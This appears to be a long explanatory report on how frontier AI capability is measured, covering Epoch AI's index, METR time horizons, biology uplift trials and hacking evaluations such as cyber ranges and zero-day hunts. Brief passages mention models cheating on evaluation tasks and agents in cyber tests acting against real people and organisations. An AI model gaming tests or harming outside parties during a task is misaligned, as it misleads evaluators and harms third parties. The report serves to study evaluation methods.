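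Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software to make its own version of the index, which it described when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Unofficial notes entitled *Epoch AI* describe a fit to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. The two versions also share much of their data, so their close match in the table above is weaker support than it looks. Internal benchmarks are less likely to have their questions leak, but outsiders cannot check them.

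### Whether progress has doubled

A scale that ranks models correctly can measure the speed of progress only if one extra point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale, as one degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has such equal units. If one person gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

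The size of the index's units comes from the logistic curve, which modellers use by convention. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve they gain 1 unit and then 2, so the yearly gain doubles. Statisticians also use lopsided S-shaped curves, which would give the same ranking from the same scores but change the relative size of the gains. The second gain is 2.7 times the first on the log-log curve, but only 1.4 times the first on the complementary log-log curve.

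This example relies on a single benchmark, and the choice of curve matters less with many overlapping ones. Lewis considers the choice a fairly minor problem, since replacing the index scores with ranks leaves the graph looking much the same. He is more concerned that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the tests change along with the models. The fitting can separate changes in the models from changes in the tests only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

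Epoch AI found that the best index score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Part of this finding holds despite Lewis's argument, because unequal units can't by themselves create a sudden break. The best models are at the same level just before and just after any given date, so smoothly stretching the scale changes both speeds by the same factor and leaves their ratio the same.

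But they can distort comparisons of longer periods, which Epoch AI's estimate depends on. The best scores were below 130 before the break and reached 154 by late 2025. If a point near 150 represented half as much improvement as a point near 120, much of the acceleration would disappear. A change in the mix of benchmarks around the same time could also produce a false break. Epoch AI finds some support in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, which also began to grow faster in 2024. Lewis suspects that the same measurement flaw could explain both results, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the time horizon by a given factor does not always represent the same increase in difficulty.

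Results for individual benchmarks and companies are more informative than the overall slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist divided the index by company and found that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once. This evidence supports the claim that each company's models began to improve faster on many benchmarks, probably when it scaled up reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish that AI in general now improves at twice its former speed.

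### Deciding about a specific danger

Training compute and pretraining loss can indicate early that a model needs closer testing. A developer that plans an unusually large training run, or sees an unusually low loss at the end of pretraining, can commission harder tests before the model is finished. Neither measure can show whether the model would help someone make a pathogen or break into a network.

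An index uses results from the finished model, but it averages over many abilities and can hide unusual strength in one of them. Suppose a model's results on 20 general benchmarks each imply a capability of 3, while its result on a hacking benchmark with a difficulty of 5 and a slope of 1 implies a capability of 5. With equal weights, the index is (20 × 3 + 5) / 21, or about 3.1. For a model at that level, the formula predicts a score of 13% on the hacking benchmark, but this model scored 50%. The gap between the two scores is much more useful than the index to someone worried about hacking, but the developer can calculate it only after running the hacking test.

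In a relative capability assessment, an index can help clear a much weaker model, as long as the developer did not train it specifically in a dangerous field. For a model near or beyond the frontier, a high score is another reason to test for specific dangers.

Thresholds that refer to overall progress are an exception. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, and the slope of an index is directly relevant to whether that has happened. METR also used an index when it assessed Anthropic. Here the assumption of equal units can affect the decision, so the developer should check whether its conclusion holds under other reasonable curves and with different sets of benchmarks.

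## Measuring capability by the length of tasks a model can finish

The points on a capability index have no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon is measured in a more familiar unit, the time a human expert needs for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of success. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours.

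Task length matters for several of the harms developers worry about. A model that fails at tasks longer than an hour's work is unlikely to replace an AI researcher or sustain a long sabotage campaign. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen note that METR's chart of rising horizons helped build support for slowing AI development.

### How METR measures a time horizon

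METR first collects tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to jobs that would take a person about 30 hours. Each task has full instructions and a clear standard of success that a program can check.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish a task in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's figure instead.

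According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set. They look for runs in which the model cheated, both with software and by reading the runs themselves, and several reviewers decide which of those runs to rescore. They also check that the model had enough computing power to finish. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. How they treat cheating can change the result a great deal, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

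Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, or how sharply the chance of success falls each time the human time doubles. Epoch AI uses the same kind of curve for its index, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. The fitting software finds the *h* and *b* that best match all the runs, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

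A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. When *p* is 0.8, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings below 16 hours. The same calculation gives the other lengths in the table.

| Chance of success | Length of task in human time |
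|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 6.1 hours, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ considerably in reliability. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon, which would matter more to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

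### What a time horizon does not mean

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for that long. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model can also run for days without doing anything that METR would count as a long task. Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, for example, is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

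The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian and Nguyen found the same pattern across models. A model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if a task's length alone determined the chance of success. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the average suggests, and a developer worried about a particular dangerous task needs to test that task.

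The horizon also does not describe all intellectual work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels, and when it tried the method on questions about videos, the time a person needed was a poor predictor of which ones the models would get right. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks that a model carries out by operating a computer, shows how far apart the levels can be. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes and none of the 17 longest, which would take about three to six hours. By then METR had measured software horizons of many hours for other leading models. Part of the difference comes from strict marking, which required a model to pass every checkpoint in a task. Even so, GPT-5.5 did not reach 50% in any group of tasks, so its horizon for this kind of work was probably well under an hour.

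An eight-hour horizon falls far short of the ability to do an employee's daily work. Even within software, METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might need far less time. Most jobs also involve other people and have goals that no program can score. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks.

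### How the measure reached its ceiling

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. When METR (2026) replaced its original suite in January, it raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The times for only five of those 31 tasks came from human attempts, and the rest were estimated.

The larger suite was adequate for about a month. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks rated above eight hours in at least some attempts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a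 notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A simplified example shows why the estimates become so unstable. Suppose a model's horizon depended entirely on ten tasks rated at 16 hours, each attempted once, with the slope fixed at 0.6. If the model solved five of them, its horizon would be 16 hours, and a sixth success would raise that to 26. If it solved eight, its horizon would be 79 hours, and a ninth success would raise that to about 200. If it solved all ten, the data would put no upper limit on the horizon. The real calculation also uses shorter tasks, but once a model solves nearly all of them, they provide little information about the top of the range.

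METR can add longer tasks, but people are expensive to hire for weeks at a time, and Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon works at that length. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one small fault, but a month-long software project usually consists of parts that different people could build separately. If most very long projects are really collections of tasks that take a week or two, a model that could reliably do those tasks might make progress on a project of any size, provided other models could plan and divide up the work. Going from a 100-hour horizon to a 1,000-hour one might then require much less new ability than going from one hour to ten. Cotra expects that this division of work would probably not succeed completely, since planning a six-month project that precisely could itself be a two-month task. She mentions a colleague's suggestion to measure difficulty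 by how long a whole team would take.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase every year.

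METR's earlier estimates of the doubling time depended on the start date used for the trend. In January it gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice makes a large difference to forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. A year of growth would raise that to 18 hours at the slowest rate, 35 hours at the middle rate and 86 hours at the fastest. The middle rate came closest to a working week of 40 hours. In January 2026, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, a figure she had already adjusted upwards from what the long-run trend implied.

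The update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

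Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than what METR would need for its own work.

A plausible explanation for the contrast with coding is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. METR's original tasks had to have answers of that kind, so the suite measured models on the type of work where training had helped them most. A long horizon on such tasks is weaker evidence of how well a model can choose a research direction, where people may need months to find out whether the choice was good. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and real tasks that its employees set.

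Trends in judgement are also much harder to measure. Calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long each task takes a human and whether the model succeeded, but a task such as designing an evaluation has no obvious pass mark. Experts have to read each answer, which limits how many they can score, and they may disagree. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

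Evaluators have less time for this kind of work before a model is released. When METR (2026) assessed Opus 5.5 for Anthropic, it had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Evaluators can learn a good deal about how a model works from five demanding tasks, but five are far too few to fit a curve of the model's success rate against the time tasks take humans.

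### Does a longer horizon always mean the same gain?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen tested this in October 2026 with METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models, up to Mythos Preview. They estimated each task's difficulty with item response theory, as Epoch AI does for benchmarks. They then fitted one flexible curve for all the models, relating human time to difficulty, with the constraint that difficulty could not fall as tasks became longer.

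The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for a model than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To test whether the bend was an artifact of the fit, Fithian and Nguyen repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them from the rest. They compared their predictions with those of a straight-line method METR had tried, which did better than METR's standard method on nearly all the measures they used. Their two models had better average scores than the straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-generation AI models with horizons of 2 to 15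 minutes, and some of the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the methods gave almost the same curves.

The flat stretch may also help explain why METR's figures for some old models have changed so much. When difficulty barely changes with human time, a slight change in a model's success rate can greatly shift the point where its curve crosses 50%. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes on the original suite to 3.6 on the larger one. However, the estimate for GPT-5, which is well above this range, rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the choice of tasks can matter at any level.

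The same analysis partly supports METR's chart as a measure of general progress. Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each model's overall ability without converting it to minutes. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's axis, they nearly matched METR's published horizons. The chart thus tracks software ability well over the range it covers, even where its minutes are misleading. Fithian and Nguyen warn that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with task length in the same way beyond about 30 hours. If difficulty hardly rises between one week and one month of human work, a modest improvement in a model could move its horizon from one to the other.

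### How errors in the human times affect the result

The human times are uncertain in both directions. METR thinks they are probably longer than an expert who already knows the project would need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that paying people to be fast and averaging only the successful attempts makes the times shorter than a typical person would need.

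METR treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on 29 November, recalculates METR's results with uncertainty in these times included. It allows for there being only a few attempts at each task, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

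The horizons themselves were much less stable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. In the example of the four engineers, if the one who gave up would have needed eight hours, the geometric mean of all four times is 2.8 hours instead of two. METR's people might also be consistently faster or slower than typical experts. If they differed from typical experts by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

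An error that changes every task's human time by the same proportion does not affect the doubling time. Suppose the frontier horizon rises from 4 hours to 16 in a year, which is two doublings. If every human time should have been half as long, the true horizons were 2 hours and 8 hours, which is still two doublings. But an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who finished them unusually quickly. If typical experts would have needed twice as long on the longest tasks only, the true rise in the example was from 4 hours to 32. That is three doublings, so the doubling time would be four months instead of six. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

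The two versions of METR's suite overlap, so having both adds only limited support for the trend. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, and warns against treating them as independent replications. For models released since 2023, changing the suite shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. The growth appears in every reasonable version of the analysis, but its speed depends on the choice of tasks and starting date.

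### Using a time horizon in a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how long a task that model can finish, and this estimate is much less certain than the trend across models. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 in task length corresponds to more than four months of progress. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 13 months of progress at that rate.

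Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of 40 hours or more, and a new model's measured horizon is 25 hours. If the human completion times could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, the true horizon is between 11 and 58 hours, so the developer cannot tell whether the model has crossed the threshold. Chance differences between runs and tasks add further uncertainty.

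The trend is more useful for planning. Even if the true horizon were only 11 hours, a successor would reach 40 hours in about seven months at the same rate of growth. The developer therefore has good reason to start building the safeguards now, whatever it decides about the current model.

A developer can avoid part of the uncertainty by comparing the new model with an older one on the same tasks. If all the human completion times are too short by the same factor, both models' horizons are too, but their ratio is still correct. The task set must still include enough tasks that the new model fails to finish.

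## Testing for help with biological weapons and for hacking

General measures such as the time horizon cannot show whether a model is dangerous in a particular field, so developers also run tests specific to biology and hacking. In both fields, testers start with questions or puzzles that take hours to run, then move on to trials and simulations that can take months. The quicker tests are mainly useful for identifying models too weak to be dangerous. A model that does badly on virology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a virus, but one that does well might still be of no use to a beginner in a laboratory.

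### Question tests in biology

Major developers use the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed, and many include images. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a test of knowledge relevant to the risk, which is much narrower than the ability to carry out an attack.

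In the version that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, each question lists several statements, and a model scores only if it selects every correct one and no incorrect one. This strict marking helps explain why experts averaged only 22.1%. If a question has five statements, an expert who judges each correctly 75% of the time will get the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). At 90% per statement, the score would be 59%, so a moderate improvement in knowledge can raise the score sharply.

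Models overtook the experts in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anthropic soon considered the test saturated, because even its older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average. Epoch AI found that most public question tests on biological risk had saturated but counted this one as an exception. The two mostly disagree about what "saturated" means. Models still had plenty of room to improve on the test, so it could be used to rank them, but it could no longer be used to show that a model knew less than an expert.

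Anthropic also gave Opus 4 two long design tasks. A score below 50% would have helped to clear the model, and one above 80% would have counted as a warning. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Both scores count only the best of five attempts, which can raise a result considerably. On a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, the same model averaged 45%, but counting its best answer from 30 attempts at each question would have raised that to 81%. Anthropic prefers the average for those questions because an attacker who can't tell which answer is right can't pick the best one, though an expert might be able to.

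Later results on design work are mixed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (October 2026) reports that models AISI tested answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

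### Planning trials

Planning trials, unlike question tests, test how people perform with a model. Some participants write a plan with a model and others without one, and specialists mark the results. An early trial by RAND, an American research institute, used models from 2023 and found no significant difference between the two groups.

Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, which produced the ratio of 2.5 against a pass mark of 2.8, had only 8 to 10 people in each group. The control group scored 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each with a margin of 13 points either way. The ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4 if those margins are 95% intervals, or from about 1.8 to 3.6 if they describe the spread between participants, and both ranges include the pass mark.

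Anthropic had also set an upper mark, beyond which it expected significant additional risk. A model would reach it with a ratio of at least 5 or a gain of at least 80 points. But the control group scored 25%, so no model could have reached the upper mark, however dangerous it was. Even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of 4 and a gain of 75 points.

A much larger planning trial came out in July 2026. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model at Amazon with 527 people who had little scientific training. Of these, 139 worked on biology:

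- 45 planned with a search engine on the first day, then revised their plans with the model on the second
- 45 planned with a search engine only
- 49 had the model from the start

Four to six specialists marked each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted the model's help as material only if some measure of quality rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The rise also had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans.

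No measure in biology met these conditions, although specialists judged that 19% of the biology plans made with the model showed expert-level instruction. Only the tests on radiological weapons produced a clear warning. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the modified model stayed below the threshold in a second round of tests.

The conditions make false alarms rare, but they also make real help easy to miss. A model that was excellent at drafting plans but useless at revising them would have passed. The comparison of first and revised plans, on the other hand, could overstate the model's help. Everyone who came back for the second day had the model, so some plans may have improved only because their writers had another day to work on them.

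### How to read an uplift ratio

An uplift ratio is the result with the model divided by the result without it. Suppose 10 of 50 people complete a task without a model (20%), and 17 or 18 of another 50 complete it with one (about 35%). The ratio is 0.35 / 0.20 = 1.75, and the difference is 15 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 50) = 0.088.

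The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about −2 to 32 points for the difference and roughly 0.9 to 3.4 for the ratio. The organisers could truthfully report "no significant uplift" even though the model might have more than tripled the success rate. They would need nearly 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 15 points. When a trial is used to rule out a danger, the top of the interval therefore matters more than the headline result.

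As the marks for Opus 4 showed, the ratio also depends on how well the control group does, which depends on its members' skill and the time and tools the organisers give them. Trials usually deny the control group any AI, so the ratio measures everything that AI adds to a search engine. A developer may also want to know how much a new release adds to the models people already have. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 for Opus 4. If the control group did equally well in both cases, Opus 4 improved on Sonnet 3.7 by a factor of only 1.65.

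Some published figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer. The paper describes the first group as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, a ratio of about 3.4. The 4.16 figure is close to the odds ratio, (0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95), or 3.9 with these rounded figures. The two ratios differ more as success becomes more common. In the example with 50 people in each group, the odds ratio is 2.15 and the ordinary ratio is 1.75.

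### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of novices doing physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience were given a set of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety filters on the models. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

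Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The intermediate results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without, a gap just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the organisers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the group with models. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,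 so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because the real rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. An earlier pilot, described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), had the opposite problem. Eight people followed basic protocols in a laboratory, and nearly everyone did well with or without Claude. The pilot found no uplift, but the task was too easy to show much about whether the model helped.

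Trials of this kind are also slow. Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in total. The results appeared six months after the last session, and developers had released stronger models by then.

### Why question tests and laboratory results disagree

In these tests, models have helped people most with answering questions and least with physical work. The rows of this table differ in their participants, models and scoring, so only the broad pattern is informative.

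| Trial | Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Written plan | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Hong and colleagues | All three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Novices with a model's help scored higher on the virology test than experts, who averaged 22.1%. But similar help made no clear difference to whether novices could finish the work in a laboratory.

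One explanation is that question tests overstate the danger. Experts write the questions in precise technical language and include the facts that matter. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which facts matter, what to ask next or whether the model's answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the group with models became less convinced that the models were helping.

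The other explanation is that the trial was too small and too short, and the models too old, to show what AI can do for a novice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of SecureBio and RAND, provide some of the best evidence for this. They re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for a DNA assembly task. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, yet only 12 people succeeded, which suggested that most of the others had failed at the hands-on stage.

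But many people had requested several components, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 people then used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 people ever had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

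If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who avoided the models' mistakes may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It also covers only one task, but more than half of the failures among the 60 came from choices that a better model could have got right.

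*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Active Site's results partly support this. More than half of the novices working without AI learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, but very few completed the whole sequence.

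Both explanations are probably partly right. The models of mid-2025 had information that novices could not put into practice even with the models' help, and they also gave wrong advice at points where an error made the task fail. More accurate models would fix only the second problem. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Repeating the trial with current models and the same tasks would show how much of the gap remains.

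Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model could not help make novel ones, because its weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce experts. Much of the testing has therefore moved from help for novices to tasks that would challenge a specialist, and suitable participants for these tests are harder to find.

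### Hacking puzzles and simulated networks

Realistic tests cost less for hacking than for biological weapons, because a model can carry out the whole task on a computer without a human participant. The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or website, and the model has to break in and read it. Software can check the answer immediately.

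AISI has 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described a year later, succeeded on these puzzles 73% of the time. On the expert tasks in a more advanced set, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

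AISI also uses hacking tasks to estimate time horizons. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months at 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, with scores near 100%. Scores that high cannot show how far ahead of the trend the models are.

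A hacking puzzle tests one skill at a time and is designed to be solvable, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. If one failed step ended a 32-step attack, a model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time would complete only 19% of attacks (0.95³²), and one that succeeded 98% of the time would complete 52%. Models can often recover from a failed step, so the real drop is smaller, but a high puzzle score doesn't guarantee that a model can complete an attack.

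To test longer attacks, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. An early version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. A later version completed it in six of ten, and was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts. In AISI's latest comparison, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

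Ten attempts are too few to rank models reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 31% to 83% for a model that succeeds six times, which overlaps widely with the 11% to 60% for one that succeeds three times. But a single success proves that a model can complete this attack in this network, whereas no planning trial can prove that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

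Evaluators can also use simulated networks to compare models from different developers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, tested a Chinese model shortly before its developer planned to publish its weights. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer restrict access to it. Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models, both in the corporate network and at writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack.

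AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. The networks are also small, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. These conditions make attacks easier than they would be against a well-defended company.

The lack of a penalty for failed attempts matters most when an attacker can try repeatedly. In a simulation without this penalty, a model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five. If defenders notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%. The results therefore apply best to small organisations with weak defences, of which there are many. Adding defenders would make the simulations more informative, but the score would then depend on how skilled the testers made them.

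### Unknown flaws in real software

In the most realistic hacking tests, testers give a model a copy of widely used software and ask it to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The model then has to show that the flaw is real, for example by making the copy crash. It cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has published, and the maintainers can confirm the result.

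Nobody knows how many flaws are left to find in a program, so testers cannot calculate what percentage a model has found. If the model finds nothing, it may be weak, or the program may be sound. Testers can calculate a score by using old versions of programs with flaws that people have since discovered, but the model may have read about those flaws in training. Testers must also isolate their copy of the program, since agents in a cyber test can end up acting against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes.

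These results can directly affect a developer's decisions. OpenAI, for example, rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity after the model found zero-days. Later in September 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in its system card, but saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. The two judgements are hard to compare because finding a new flaw with known techniques is different from inventing a new technique, and each company sets its own thresholds.

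### Checking the results against the world

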